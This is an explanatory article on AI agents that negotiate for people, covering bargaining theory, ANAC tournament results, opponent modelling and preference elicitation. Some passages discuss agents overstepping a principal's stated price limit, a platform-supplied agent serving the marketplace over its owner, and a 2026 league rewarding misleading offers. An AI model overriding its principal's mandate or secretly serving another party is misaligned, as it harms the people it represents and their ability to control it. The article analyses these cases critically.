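# AI agents that negotiate for people, and how accurately they model what those people want

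## What it means to bargain for someone else

Automated negotiation is the use of computer programs to bargain for people and organisations. The program, or agent, makes and answers offers, and can accept one. The party it acts for is its principal. The other party is the counterparty, which may be a person, a firm or another program. Computer scientists have studied such agents since the 1990s, but for a long time the work had little commercial result. *When Will Negotiation Agents Be Able to Represent Us?* (Baarslag, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) reported that truly autonomous negotiators had rarely reached real-world use. Newer agents run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and negotiate in ordinary English.

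In December 2025, two AI agents haggled over a folding bicycle that was about ten years old and needed work. The seller's agent asked for $75. The buyer's agent brought up the tyres and the latch and offered $55, the seller's agent proposed $65, and the buyer's agent agreed. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes the week-long office market where this happened, in which both agents ran on the company's language model, Claude. Neither the seller nor the buyer approved the price, because nobody could step in once trading began. In a parallel run of the market, a weaker model acting for the same seller sold the bicycle to the same buyer for $38.

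Delegating negotiation to an agent saves time and makes smaller deals worth negotiating. Few people would give up an evening to get another $10 for an old bicycle. Economists use the term transaction costs for the effort of finding a partner, agreeing terms and checking that the other side keeps to them. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect agents to cut these costs sharply. An agent can collect many quotes at once and keep trying after failures that would wear a person out. Baarslag and colleagues add that many people avoid negotiating altogether, out of fear or lack of skill.

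According to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026), a trade-press report, Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone use AI agents to negotiate binding contracts with suppliers, in deals too numerous for any human team to handle. Vladimir Keil, who runs the procurement-agent company Lio, said in an October 2026 podcast that large companies used to ignore purchases under $50,000 because they had no staff to negotiate them. A Chinese account of the podcast, 鲍's *a16z对话：企业级软件都将被AI Agent重做一遍*, also reports his argument that even a mediocre agent carries almost no risk, since any negotiation is better than none. Keil has a commercial interest in this argument, and it holds only where the company would otherwise pay the bill as it stands. An agent that can negotiate delivery dates or the length of the contract can leave the company worse off than the original bill would have.

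### The arithmetic of a bargain

The bicycle sale had a single issue, the price. An issue is any item the parties have to settle. Anthropic does not report the lowest price the owner would have taken, so suppose it was $30. That figure is the owner's reservation value, or limit, which is the worst terms a principal would accept before walking away. Suppose also that the buyer would have paid up to $80. Every price from $30 to $80 then leaves both sides at least as well off as no sale, and this range is the zone of possible agreement. If the buyer's limit had been $25, there would have been no zone, and competent agents would have parted without a deal.

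A party's surplus is the difference between the agreed price and its limit, the worst price it would accept. If the seller will take no less than $30 and the buyer will pay no more than $80, a price of $65 gives the seller a surplus of $35 and the buyer a surplus of $15. A price of $38 gives the seller $8 and the buyer $42. The total surplus is $50 at either price.

A deal is Pareto-efficient if no change to it could help one side without hurting the other. The $38 and $65 bicycle sales were both efficient, since any extra dollar for the seller would have come from the buyer. But the owner received $27 less in the $38 sale, so efficiency is a weak standard for an agent that sells things.

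To choose among efficient deals, theorists often use a rule that John Nash published in 1950, which selects the deal with the largest product of the two surpluses. At $38 the Nash product is 8 × 42 = 336, at $65 it is 35 × 15 = 525, and at $55 it reaches its maximum of 25 × 25 = 625. Nash derived the rule from conditions that a reasonable settlement ought to meet. One is that removing deals nobody would have chosen should not change the answer.

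The agents use the alternating-offers protocol, in which the parties take turns and each may accept the last offer, make a new one or leave. As *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) recounts, Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1982 that when delay reduces the value of a deal, this procedure has a single outcome from which neither side could gain by departing at any stage, and that this outcome is essentially Nash's. Suppose each round of delay shrinks the surplus by a tenth. The party who opens keeps a share *x* and must leave the other side as much as it could get by refusing and opening the next round itself, which is 0.9*x*. So 1 − *x* = 0.9*x*, and *x* is about 0.53. A seller who opened would get about $56 for the bicycle, and the price approaches $55 as the loss from each round of delay shrinks.

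In Rubinstein's theory the other side accepts the first offer, because each party knows the other's limit and patience. Real agents have to haggle because they usually know neither, although the buyer's agent in the bicycle sale had told the whole market that it could spend up to $100. Patience may also differ when agents negotiate. Shahidi and colleagues point out that delay uses an agent's computing power but a person's time and attention, so an agent can open talks over a holiday rental more than a year ahead and run many negotiations at once. Its principal may still be in a hurry.

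With two issues the principal's priorities start to matter. The usual way to write them down is a utility function, a rule that gives each possible deal a number, higher for deals the principal prefers. In the simplest version, the additive one, the total is a sum of weight times value over the issues:

U(x) = w₁v₁(x₁) + w₂v₂(x₂) + …

Here v₁(x₁) is how much the principal likes the proposed terms on the first issue, from 0 to 1, and the weight w₁ is the share of total utility that depends on that issue. The weights add up to 1.

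Suppose a job candidate and an employer have to settle the salary ($60,000, $65,000 or $70,000) and the days of home working per week (one, two or three). On each issue, each side scores its worst option 0, the middle one 0.5 and its best one 1. The candidate weights salary at 0.4 and home working at 0.6. The employer weights salary at 0.7 and home working at 0.3.

| Deal | Candidate's utility | Employer's utility |
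|---|---|---|
| $65,000, two days | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| $70,000, one day | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| $60,000, three days | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| $65,000, three days | 0.80 | 0.35 |

Both sides do better with the low salary and three days at home than by meeting in the middle on both issues, though the middle looks fair. An agent that mistakenly gave the candidate's salary more weight than days at home would push for higher pay and miss the better deal.

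The choice of deal also depends on what each side gets if talks fail. If failing to agree is worth 0.2 to the employer, and the candidate's present job is worth 0.3 to the candidate, the Nash product, which multiplies the two sides' surpluses over these fallbacks, favours $60,000 with three days (0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15) over $65,000 with three days (0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075). If the present job is worth 0.55 instead, the product favours the $65,000 deal (0.0375 against 0.025), so the better fallback gains the candidate $5,000 a year. Vente, Kimmig and colleagues (2020), in *The current state of automated negotiation theory*, give the formula with raw utilities in place of surpluses. That version picks $60,000 whatever the present job is worth, and it is reliable only when failing to agree is worth zero to both sides.

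### Three meanings of "faithful"

"Faithful" can mean several things when it describes a negotiating agent. Baarslag and colleagues apply the word to the preference model, the agent's estimate of its principal's utility function and limit. For them, an agent needs an accurate model of what someone wants before it can represent that person faithfully. Shahidi and colleagues list knowledge of the principal's preferences as a separate virtue, and call an agent faithful if it acts on those preferences to the principal's benefit. An owner who has just handed over a bicycle for $38 may have a third question, whether it was a good deal.

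An agent acts faithfully if it stays within its mandate and acts for the principal's benefit, given what it knows. The mandate is what the principal has authorised the agent to accept, disclose or promise. An outcome is faithful if the principal would endorse the deal when fully informed about it and the alternatives. An agent can act faithfully without reaching a faithful outcome, or reach one without acting faithfully, and an accurate model of the principal's preferences does not guarantee either.

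Take the owner with the $30 limit. In the opening interview the owner mentions that a friend got $50 for a similar bicycle, and the agent records $50 as the limit. The only buyer offers $45 and will not move. The agent refuses, as a loyal agent with a $50 limit should, and the bicycle stays in the hallway. The agent's conduct was faithful, and the owner would have taken the money. (A wrong limit can also shift the price of deals that do go through.)

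An agent can know the owner's limit and still have a bad incentive. Suppose a marketplace supplies the agent, earns a commission on every sale, and has programmed it to close with the first bidder above the owner's limit of $30. The first bidder happens to offer $78, and the owner is delighted and would still be delighted after seeing every other bid. The outcome is what the owner wanted, but only by luck, because the agent was serving the marketplace. Shahidi and colleagues warn that agents supplied by a platform may steer deals towards the platform's interests. Accurate knowledge can even make an agent's disloyalty cost the owner more, since a buyer who learns from the agent that the limit is $30 has little reason to offer more than $31.

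An agent can also do everything right and fail. It has the correct limit, holds out all week, and sells the bicycle for $38, the best bid it could find. The owner then learns of a collector who would have paid $200. A fully informed owner would have refused the $38, but the agent is not to blame.

In a real case from Anthropic's market that is harder to classify, an agent bought one employee a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Anthropic called this an uncannily accurate model of the man's preferences. The agent did model his taste accurately, but it misjudged his utility, because a second identical snowboard is worth much less to someone who has the first. The interviews before trading lasted less than ten minutes, and possessions evidently did not always come up.

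Asking principals whether they are happy is easy, but it cannot replace these distinctions, because satisfaction is a poor guide to whether a deal was good. Participants in Anthropic's study rated their deals on a seven-point scale, with 4 as a fair deal. Deals by the stronger model averaged 4.05 and deals by the weaker model averaged 4.06, even though the weaker model had got worse prices.

### The seller who says $450

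The obvious test of an agent's model is whether it matches what the principal really prefers, but that can be hard to pin down. Suppose a seller tells an agent not to sell a good road bicycle for less than $450. After a week, the only serious buyer makes a final offer of $445, and the agent cannot reach the seller. If the agent refuses, the seller will regret it and say so. It is then unclear whether the seller's limit was the stated $450 or something lower.

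One answer is that the seller's minimum is $450, because that is what the seller said, and the agent should refuse anything lower. Baarslag and colleagues observe that people who negotiate for a union or a company can only make deals within certain margins, and agency law also starts from what the principal authorised. A firm limit also protects the seller from a patient buyer. If $445 is close enough to $450, then $440 is close enough to $445, and a buyer who discovers that the agent works this way will keep pushing. But people state limits loosely. They like round numbers, and some name a higher figure than they mean so that the agent will fight harder.

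A rival answer, with a long history in philosophy, goes by what the seller would want if they knew the facts, rather than by what they said. Heathwood's *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (2014) discusses the view that what is good for people is getting what they want, and tests it on someone who craves cherry pie but doesn't know they have developed a severe allergy to cherries. The standard fix is to count only what a person would want if they knew and vividly appreciated all the relevant facts. An informed seller would know that no better bid was coming and would take the $445.

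The philosopher James Griffin objected to this repair. A fully educated version of himself might love caviar, he argued, but serving it to him now, with his palate untrained, would not benefit him. Defenders replied that the test should be what the informed self would want for the actual, uninformed one. But an informed self might despise the ignorant one and wish it ill. If we stipulate that the informed self wants only what is good for the actual self, the account becomes circular, because it was meant to explain what is good.

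Heathwood's simpler solution is to count all of the person's actual desires. Eating the pie satisfies one desire and frustrates many others, such as the desire not to be sick. Similarly, the bicycle seller wants not to go below $450, but also wants the money and an empty hallway. Refusing $445 satisfies the first desire and frustrates the other two, which explains the regret without having to imagine a better-informed seller.

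More importantly for the design of an agent, though, these are theories of well-being. They address what is good for the seller but leave open who may decide to sell the bicycle. It can be true both that the seller would be better off with $445 and that the agent had no right to accept it. It is therefore natural to judge the agent's conduct by the stated limit and the outcome by the informed preference. Judging conduct by the informed preference as well would be dangerous, because the maker of a disobedient agent could defend almost any breach of instructions as what the principal would want if better informed.

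Both answers assume that the seller had a preference about $445 before the offer arrived. Many psychologists doubt this. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) sums up their evidence, including Paul Slovic's 1995 argument that people build preferences on the spot from whatever considerations seem relevant. People will choose one option over another and then rate the rejected option higher. They respond differently to a 90% survival rate and a 10% mortality rate. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) counts measurement among the processes that construct preferences. If that is right, the interview that produced the $450 figure helped create it, and a differently worded question might have produced $430.

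People judge an offer against a reference point. An offer of $445 is a $5 loss to a seller who compares it with their stated limit of $450, but a $45 gain to one who compares it with the $400 a neighbour got. Baarslag and colleagues also cite research in which people's willingness to accept an agreement depended partly on whether they had lost face, whether the other side had listened, and how the talks had affected the relationship.

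The most direct evidence comes from Curhan, Neale and Ross (2004), *Dynamic Valuation*, an experiment in which people played a student or a financial aid officer and exchanged proposals for a loan face to face. Participants came to like proposals more after making or accepting them. Those playing officers also rated proposals lower because they came from the other side, though those playing students did not. These effects depended on whether participants had talked before the first offers and whether they had rated proposals beforehand, which is roughly what an agent's opening interview asks a principal to do. The first result suggests a problem for delegation, because a principal whose agent negotiates has made no proposals to grow fond of and may like the same deal less. That is a conjecture, since nobody in the experiment had an agent.

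If preferences form along the way, an agent should bring its principal real offers and explanations instead of asking once for a number. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, asked 25 people to imagine buying a sweater and questioned them about ten of its features. Every participant needed examples or an explanation for at least one feature. People stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after an explanation. These figures are weaker support than they appear, because any answer that was not blank counted as a preference, and the study's formal model gives each shopper a fixed target item from the start. The model therefore treats shoppers as discovering what they already want, whereas Slovic describes people as constructing their preferences.

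An agent that chooses which comparisons to mention also helps shape the preference it then satisfies. A seller who hears about the neighbour's $400 will probably be pleased with $445, but may find the same offer insulting after hearing that a similar bicycle sold for $500. Endorsement after a selective briefing is weak evidence that the outcome is faithful, so the test requires that the seller be informed about the alternatives as well as the deal.

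The idea that preferences form along the way probably applies little to the seller with the road bicycle. Shahidi and colleagues contrast someone selling a home, who mostly trades price against speed, with someone buying one, who may care about dozens of things from the commute to the neighbourhood schools. The idea fits the buyer best, because every viewing brings unfamiliar features. The bicycle seller's problem was probably simpler. The seller gave a price when asked for one, but also cared about how long the sale would take. Shahidi and colleagues call this kind of gap a limit of the principal's articulation, as opposed to a misreading by the agent. An instruction to hold out for $450 until Sunday and then take anything above $430 would have prevented the regret and made clear what the agent was allowed to do.

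## Negotiating programs and how they model the other side

A negotiating agent has to decide what to offer and when to accept, and it does both better with some idea of what the other side wants. In *Decoupling Negotiating Agents to Explore the Space of Negotiation Strategies*, Baarslag, Hindriks and colleagues divided the classical agent into a bidding strategy, an opponent model and an acceptance strategy, a design called the BOA architecture after the parts' initials. Tournaments had shown which agents scored highest but revealed little about why. With the parts separated, a researcher can put one agent's opponent model into another agent and see how the score changes.

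The job negotiation shows how the bidding strategy, opponent model and acceptance strategy work together. The candidate cares more about home working (a weight of 0.6) and the employer about salary (0.7). If the bidding strategy of the candidate's agent calls for a deal worth at least 0.6 to the candidate, two of the nine possible deals are close to that target. A salary of $60,000 with three days at home is worth 0.6, and $70,000 with two days is worth 0.7. The employer values the $60,000 deal at 0.70 and the $70,000 deal at 0.15. Without an opponent model, the agent would probably propose the $70,000 deal and be refused. With a model that shows how much the employer cares about salary, it can propose the $60,000 deal, which is worth 0.1 less to the candidate but which the employer may well accept. If the employer makes a counteroffer, the acceptance strategy determines whether the agent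 takes it. A simple rule is to accept any offer at least as good for the candidate as the one the agent was about to make.

### How fast to give way

The simplest bidding strategies watch only the clock. They set a target for every moment of the negotiation, and the agent proposes deals worth about that much:

target = Pmin + (Pmax − Pmin)(1 − F(t)), where F(t) = k + (1 − k)t^(1/e)

Time *t* runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the deadline. Pmax is the most the agent asks for and Pmin the least it will take, so F(t) is the share of that range it has given up by time *t*. The constant *k* is the share it gives up in its first offer, normally 0. The agent's concession timing depends on *e*. If *e* is below 1, the agent holds out until near the deadline, which researchers call a Boulware strategy, after a General Electric executive known for making one offer and sticking to it. If *e* is above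 1, the agent gives way early and is called a Conceder. Baarslag, Fujita and colleagues (2013) set *e* at 0.2 for the Boulware agent and 2 for the Conceder in *Evaluating practical negotiating agents*.

The rule applies to utilities, but when price is the only issue it can apply directly to dollars. For example, the seller of the folding bicycle has an opening price of $75 and an assumed limit of $30. Halfway through the negotiation, F(t) for the stubborn agent is 0.5⁵, or 0.031, so it has given up 3% of its $45 range. For the yielding agent, F(t) is √0.5, or 0.707, so it has given up 71%.

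| Time used | Stubborn agent (e = 0.2) | Yielding agent (e = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | $74.96 | $52.50 |
| 50% | $73.59 | $43.18 |
| 90% | $48.43 | $32.31 |
| 100% | $30.00 | $30.00 |

If the buyer's agent raises its offer at a constant rate, from $40 at the start to $80 at the deadline, the yielding agent meets it at about $51, with 28% of the time gone. The stubborn agent meets it at about $68, with 69% gone. Both sellers have the same limit and face the same buyer, so the stubborn agent gets about $17 more only because it concedes more slowly.

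Some agents respond to the other side's behavior as well as to the time left. Nice Tit-for-Tat, which competed in 2011, answered each concession with one of its own. Agents also differ in which offers they accept. In the first minute of a three-minute session, BRAMAgent, from the same year, accepted only offers worth at least 93% of the best utility it could get. It then lowered that threshold in fixed steps, reaching 20% in the last five seconds.

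### What the tournaments tested

Before 2010, researchers typically tested a new agent on their own scenario against simple opponents, so nobody could compare the results. GENIUS, a simulation platform, gave researchers common scenarios and a set of rival agents. The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) began on GENIUS in 2010 with seven teams. Each competing agent knew its own utility function but had no information about the other side's preferences or strategy. The table draws on ANAC's published history of its leagues.

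| Year | What the organisers added |
|---|---|
| 2010 | Two agents and several issues, with three minutes for each agent |
| 2011 | Deals that lose value as time passes |
| 2012 | Private reservation values |
| 2013 | Learning across several scenarios |
| 2014 | Very large scenarios, in which the value of one issue can depend on another |
| 2015 | More than two parties |
| 2017 | Separate leagues for bargaining with people and for the board game Diplomacy |
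| 2018 | Repeated encounters among several agents |
| 2019 | Factories trading in a supply chain; principals whose preferences the agent has to ask about |
| 2021 | Learning from every earlier encounter as the tournament goes on |

In 2010 almost every negotiation used all the available time, because waiting didn't reduce a deal's value. To address this, some scenarios from 2011 onward had a discount factor *d*, which made a deal at time *t* worth its utility multiplied by d^t. In one, a laptop sale, *d* was 0.424, so a deal struck halfway through kept 65% of its value and a deal at the deadline kept 42%. Private reservation values made refusals harder to interpret, because an agent that doesn't know what the counterparty gets from walking away can't tell a bluff from a real limit.

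Researchers have studied the 2011 competition most closely. Eighteen teams each submitted an agent and a scenario. Every agent negotiated with every other agent in every scenario, once on each side, with three minutes per session. The eight best went on to a final with eight scenarios of their own, and Baarslag and colleagues later reran that final 30 times. The scenarios ranged from one with three possible deals to Energy, with 390,625, in which an electricity distributor and a large customer bargained over how much power the customer would save in each of eight periods of the day. An agent's score was its average utility over all its negotiations, with zero for a failure to agree.

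HardHeaded won with a score of 0.749, followed by Gahboninho with 0.740 and IAMhaggler2011 with 0.686. The result surprised the organisers because HardHeaded was one of the less flexible entries. It lowered its demands on a schedule its makers had fixed in advance, and used a simple opponent model only to choose among offers that were about equally good for itself. IAMhaggler2011 kept updating its forecast of the opponent's behaviour and adjusted its concessions accordingly.

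To find out why tough agents did better, the researchers measured each agent's concession rate, which is how far its lowest demand fell during a negotiation, on a scale from 0 (it never moved) to 1 (it offered the other side's favourite deal). In the three-deal scenario, each side gets 1 from its own favourite, 0.3 from the compromise and 0.16 from the other side's favourite, so an agent that lowers its demand as far as the compromise and no further has a concession rate of (1 − 0.3)/(1 − 0.16), or 0.83. The researchers then ran the finalists and a few simple strategies against a program that conceded at a constant rate. HardHeaded's concession rate was 0.04 and IAMhaggler2011's was 0.42. Across all the agents, the concession rate accounted for 86% of the variation in utility, and agents that conceded less got more. When these two agents negotiated with each other, HardHeaded averaged 0.913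 and IAMhaggler2011 averaged 0.611.

In *The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, 2010–2015*, a review of the first six years, Baarslag, Aydoğan and colleagues (2015) drew from this the general lesson that uncooperative agents will exploit nice ones where no human emotions are involved. They also concluded that no strategy was best everywhere, since results depended on the size of the scenario, the degree of conflict and the opponents.

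The 2011 results show how much the success of a tough strategy depends on the opponents. HardHeaded did well because most of the other agents eventually adapted to its demands. In the Energy scenario, two copies of HardHeaded never reached a deal, and both scored zero. ValueModelAgent averaged only 0.037 in that scenario against the other finalists. It refused any deal worth less than 0.7 to it. Two agents with that rule could never have agreed in Energy, because the product of their utilities would have to be at least 0.49, and the largest product possible in that scenario was 0.687², or about 0.47.

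Gahboninho was more robust. It used its first few offers to test whether the counterparty was adapting to it. If so, it gave up almost nothing, but it gave way to a stubborn counterparty to avoid losing the deal. In Energy, the stable mixture of eight agents was seven Gahboninhos and one HardHeaded, meaning that no agent could do better by switching to another finalist's strategy. The lone HardHeaded scored highest, but a Gahboninho that switched to HardHeaded would have lowered its own score.

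A principal also has reason to be wary of the winner. Most teams had submitted small, cooperative scenarios in which both sides could get nearly everything they wanted, so a stubborn agent seldom lost a deal. A tournament also averages each failure with hundreds of successes, whereas a candidate with one job offer bears the full loss if the negotiation fails. That candidate might sensibly prefer an agent that finishes third but always reaches an agreement.

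### The leagues since 2019

The Supply Chain Management League, which started in 2019, moved the competition closer to commerce. Each agent runs a factory, buys materials and sells products in many simultaneous negotiations, and pays a penalty if it fails to deliver. For several years, every finalist could beat the previous year's winner. That pattern began to break in 2025, when the 2024 winner of one of the league's two tracks again had the highest score, according to Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues (2026), in *[COMP25] The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results*. The 2025 competition had 42 teams.

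In the main league in 2025, each agent negotiated with several counterparties in turn, and its score depended on the combined results. In one scenario, the agent was a job hunter who collected offers and kept only the best. An offer in hand affects how hard such an agent should push in the next negotiation, since a worse offer adds nothing. The number of combined outcomes grows exponentially, and several agents ran out of memory. The two agents that tied for first place handled this very differently. RUFL built a tree of possible future deals, up to a certain depth, and estimated their probabilities. SAC Agent used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to set its concession rate, and bargained as though no further deals would follow. Despite SAC Agent's result, Aydoğan and colleagues argue that ignoring future deals limits an agent's performance.

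Agents are also negotiating against people again. Visitors to an AI conference played 1,456 negotiations against agents in a 2025 pilot, and the Human-Agent Negotiation League ran in full for the first time in 2026. According to ANAC's *Human-Agent Negotiation*, the league's agents exchange offers and free text with a person, and agents can win either for the advantage they gain or for how people rate them. Entrants may assemble an agent from BOA components or rewrite a language model's prompts. ANAC planned an optional first round in which language models would play the human side, before hiring human negotiators online. For 2027, it has announced a league in which an agent and a person team up against a third party.

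### Working out what the other side wants

Some opponent models predict behaviour. IAMhaggler2011's model, for instance, estimated when the counterparty would make its best offers. Other models estimate preferences, meaning the weights and values in the counterparty's utility function. *Learning about the opponent in automated bilateral negotiation*, a survey by Baarslag, sorts existing models by learning technique. Two of the techniques, counting and Bayesian updating, are simple enough to work through by hand.

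Suppose the employer opens with $60,000 and one day at home, then offers two days, then three, without changing the salary. Negotiators usually give way first on whatever matters least to them, so the candidate's agent can infer that the employer cares more about salary. To estimate the weights, the agent can start both at 0.5, add 0.1 to an issue's weight each time the employer leaves that issue unchanged, and then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1. Salary rises to 0.7 and home working stays at 0.5, which become 0.58 and 0.42 after rescaling. The true weights are 0.7 and 0.3, so the agent ranks the issues correctly but underestimates the difference between them.

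An agent can also count how often each option appears. HardHeaded did this with every offer it received, and BRAMAgent with the latest ten. In the example, $60,000 appears in all three offers, so by this count it is the employer's favourite salary. One, two and three days appear once each, so the agent can't use the count to infer which the employer likes best, but it can get a clue from the order of the offers.

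Counting works poorly against an opponent that concedes little. If the employer keeps repeating its first offer, every issue stays unchanged, all the weights rise together, and the agent learns nothing about the employer's priorities.

A Bayesian model starts from a list of possible utility functions for the counterparty and gives each a probability. After every offer it raises the probability of the functions that make the offer likely and lowers the rest. The update has the form

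P(h | offer) ∝ P(offer | h) × P(h)

where *h* is one of the possible functions. The difficult part is P(offer | h), how likely the offer would be if *h* were true. Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation*, follow a method that Koen Hindriks and Dmytro Tykhonov published in 2008. They assume that the counterparty lowers its target over time, and they treat an offer as likely if its utility under *h* is close to the target:

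P(offer | h) ∝ exp(−(U_h(offer) − u′)² / 2σ²)

Here u′ is the utility the counterparty is assumed to be aiming for at that moment, and σ sets how far its offers may deviate from u′.

An agent might face one of two types of employer, each with a starting probability of 50%. The salary-minded employer gives salary a weight of 0.7 and home working 0.3, and the office-minded employer does the reverse. The opening offer of $60,000 and one day at home is worth 1 to both, so the probabilities don't change. The second offer, with two days, is worth 0.85 to the salary-minded employer and 0.65 to the office-minded one. If the agent assumes a target of 0.9 and sets σ at 0.2, the formula gives 0.97 and 0.46, and the probability of the salary-minded employer rises to 68%. The third offer, with three days, is worth 0.70 to the salary-minded employer and 0.30 to the office-minded one. With an assumed target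 of 0.8, the formula gives 0.88 and 0.04, and the probability rises to 98%.

The estimate is much more precise than the one from counting, partly because the list of possibilities included the right answer from the start. The estimate also depends heavily on the assumed target. If the agent had assumed that the employer was conceding quickly, with its target already down to 0.65 by its second offer, that offer would have fitted the office-minded employer perfectly, and the probability of the salary-minded employer would have fallen to 38%. The agent cannot tell from a single offer whether a second day at home is a small concession from an employer who cares about pay or a large one from an employer in a hurry. Real negotiations also have more than two issues, and the number of possible rankings grows so fast that practical versions of the method have to approximate.

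Both techniques treat the counterparty's offers as honest evidence of its preferences. In 2026, however, the main ANAC league rewarded agents for making misleading offers. The rules, in ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League (ANL) 2026* (2026), give the example of two people dividing a fruit basket. Anna likes cherries best and bananas least, and she knows that Bart likes bananas best. She pretends to love bananas too, then gives them up in return for the cherries and all the apples.

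An agent's score in this league combined its surplus, as a share of the largest it could have had, with its share of one extra point, which the two agents divided in proportion to the accuracy of their opponent models. To measure accuracy, the organisers compared each agent's estimated ranking of the possible deals with the other side's true ranking, using a correlation that runs from −1 (exactly reversed) to 1 (identical), and rescaled it to run from 0 to 1. If Anna's model of Bart scores 0.8 and Bart's model of Anna scores 0.4, Anna gets two thirds of the point and Bart one third. An agent with no opponent model got none of it. Each part of the score had a maximum of 1, so misleading the other side could count for as much as the deal. ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League* lists 32 agents for the official tournament, which ended in August.

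Misleading offers carry little risk early on, when nobody expects the other side to accept. But outside a tournament they can hurt the party that makes them. Suppose the salary-minded employer convinces the candidate's agent that it mostly wants people in the office. When the agent's target falls to 0.4, it looks for the acceptable deal that such an employer would like best, and proposes $70,000 with one day at home. This deal is worth 0.4 to the candidate but actually worth only 0.3 to the employer. With a correct model, the agent would have proposed $60,000 with three days at home, worth 0.6 to the candidate and 0.7 to the employer.

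### How much a better opponent model is worth

In the classical tournaments, agents gained surprisingly little from better estimates of the other side's preferences. *Automated Configuration of Negotiation Strategies* (2020) uses a simple counting method, the Smith frequency model, and cites an earlier comparison in which it did almost as well as a perfect opponent model. If so, more sophisticated methods have little room to improve on it.

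The 2011 rankings fit this. TheNegotiator was the only finalist that did not model its opponent, and its score was statistically indistinguishable from those of three agents that did. Gahboninho came second although it chose at random among the offers that met its target, regardless of which the other side would prefer. Random choice worked because two agents could exchange tens of thousands of offers in three minutes, so in most scenarios one of them would eventually propose a deal that suited both. Baarslag and colleagues doubted that this was realistic and suggested a minimum delay between offers. Aydoğan and colleagues report that the 2025 winners in the supply-chain league, like the 2024 winners, relied on rules of thumb specific to the game and put less effort into complex opponent models.

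A purchasing agent that writes to a supplier may get only a few replies, so it cannot find a good deal by trying every possible offer and has to learn more from each reply. The supplier's agent will also say things that the early programs could not interpret, for instance that the delivery date matters because a warehouse is closing.

Konishi and colleagues built a hybrid that uses such remarks. A language model reads each message and records what it refers to (an issue, an option, or a comparison between two of them) and whether the speaker is for or against it. The program then uses Bayes' rule to update its estimate of what the speaker wants. It sets the probability that a party would voice a preference for an issue equal to the weight that party gives the issue, a rule known as Luce's choice axiom. A remark that pay is the employer's main concern therefore has a probability of 0.7 if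 the employer is salary-minded and 0.3 if it is office-minded. If the remark accompanies the second offer in the example above, it raises the probability that the employer is salary-minded from 68% to 83%.

They tested the hybrid on a negotiation among six parties over building a sports facility. The parties, all played by the language model GPT-4.1, had 24 rounds to settle five issues. Of the 720 possible deals, only three were acceptable to all six parties. Another 18 were acceptable to five, including the two that held a veto. The researchers ran each method 500 times, and the table gives the results when all six parties used the same method.

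| How agents estimated the others' preferences | All six agreed | At least five agreed, including both veto holders |
|---|---|---|
| No explicit estimate | 37% | 76% |
| The language model guessed the scores directly | 32% | 69% |
| Bayesian updating from offers | 56% | 92% |
| Bayesian updating from offers and remarks (the hybrid) | 62% | 89% |

Here an opponent model helped a lot, and most of the gain came from the older Bayesian method. Adding remarks raised full agreement by six points and lowered partial agreement by three. When only the party that made the final proposal used an opponent model, the remarks made little difference. Full agreement was 46% with them and 45% without, and partial agreement was 78% with them and 82% without.

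The agents' main difficulty was recognising which earlier proposal to return to at the end. Even without explicit estimates of everyone's preferences, an agent proposed an acceptable deal at some point in 97% of the runs, but only 76% of the runs ended with one. Such estimates would help most with choosing among the earlier proposals.

Average accuracy explains only part of the ranking. The researchers compared the leading party's estimates with the true scores and found a mean squared error of 159 for the hybrid, 163 for the language model's direct guesses and 189 for Bayesian updating from offers. The direct guesses led to the fewest agreements, even though on average they were almost as accurate as the hybrid's estimates and more accurate than those based on offers alone. Konishi and colleagues suggest that the hybrid did well because its errors were more evenly spread across the parties.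 This is plausible in a negotiation where badly misjudging one party can prevent a deal, but the averages could also hide errors on the few options that decided the outcome.

The hybrid assumes that remarks are broadly truthful. It also treats an offer and the remark that comes with it as independent evidence. If an employer offers $60,000 and explains that pay is its main concern, the offer and the remark convey roughly the same information, but the calculation counts it twice. The agent may then be more confident in its estimate than it should be.

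### The agent's own side

All these agents tried to learn the other side's preferences but took their own side's as given. *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (2025) describes the utility functions in ANAC as private and fixed during a negotiation. *ChargingBoul* (2025), which describes an agent from the 2022 league, likewise says that agents bargain from predefined preference profiles. In the 2026 league, the agent still had full access to its own utility function and reservation value. Except in 2019 and 2020, when agents had to ask for preference information, the main league supplied each agent's own preferences before the bargaining began. The organisers knew this was a simplification. ANAC suggests that a competition could change the profiles during a negotiation, to imitate people whose preferences form as they negotiate.

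The simplification made sense for comparing strategies, because a low score then had to come from poor bargaining. An agent working for a real candidate has to build a preference model of the candidate as well as an opponent model of the employer, and the evidence for the two is very different. The employer chooses its offers strategically and may want to mislead, but it has to be careful because the candidate's agent could accept any of them. The candidate wants the agent to understand and will answer a direct question, but the answer may be vague or depend on the question's wording, and the candidate risks nothing by answering carelessly.

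The agent is also more likely to discover its mistakes about the employer than its mistakes about the candidate. When it misjudges the employer, the employer turns down its proposals, and each refusal helps correct the opponent model. But nobody in the negotiation has a reason to object to a mistake about the candidate. The employer will readily sign a contract that suits the candidate badly, and the agent will count it as a success.

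## Asking the person what they want when questions are costly

Asking the candidate for a complete utility function before the talks begin may prevent such mistakes in a small negotiation. Salary and home working, with three options each, make nine deals, and a patient candidate could score them all. But each added issue multiplies the number of deals. The Energy scenario in the 2011 competition had only eight issues with five options each, yet these made 390,625 deals. Scoring them at ten seconds each would take 45 days without a break.

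If the utility function is additive, the customer in that scenario has to supply only a weight for each issue and a value for each option, 48 numbers in total. These are also hard to give, because few people know whether home working makes up 0.6 or 0.7 of what they want from a job. Campigotto, Battiti and Passerini (2015), in *Learning Modulo Theories for preference elicitation in hybrid domains*, add that people often can't say what they want until they have seen some possible results. If the value of one issue depends on another, the customer has to supply even more numbers. *Automated Negotiation with Gaussian Process-based Utility Models* points out that much of that effort would be wasted, because many of the combinations would never appeal to the other side.

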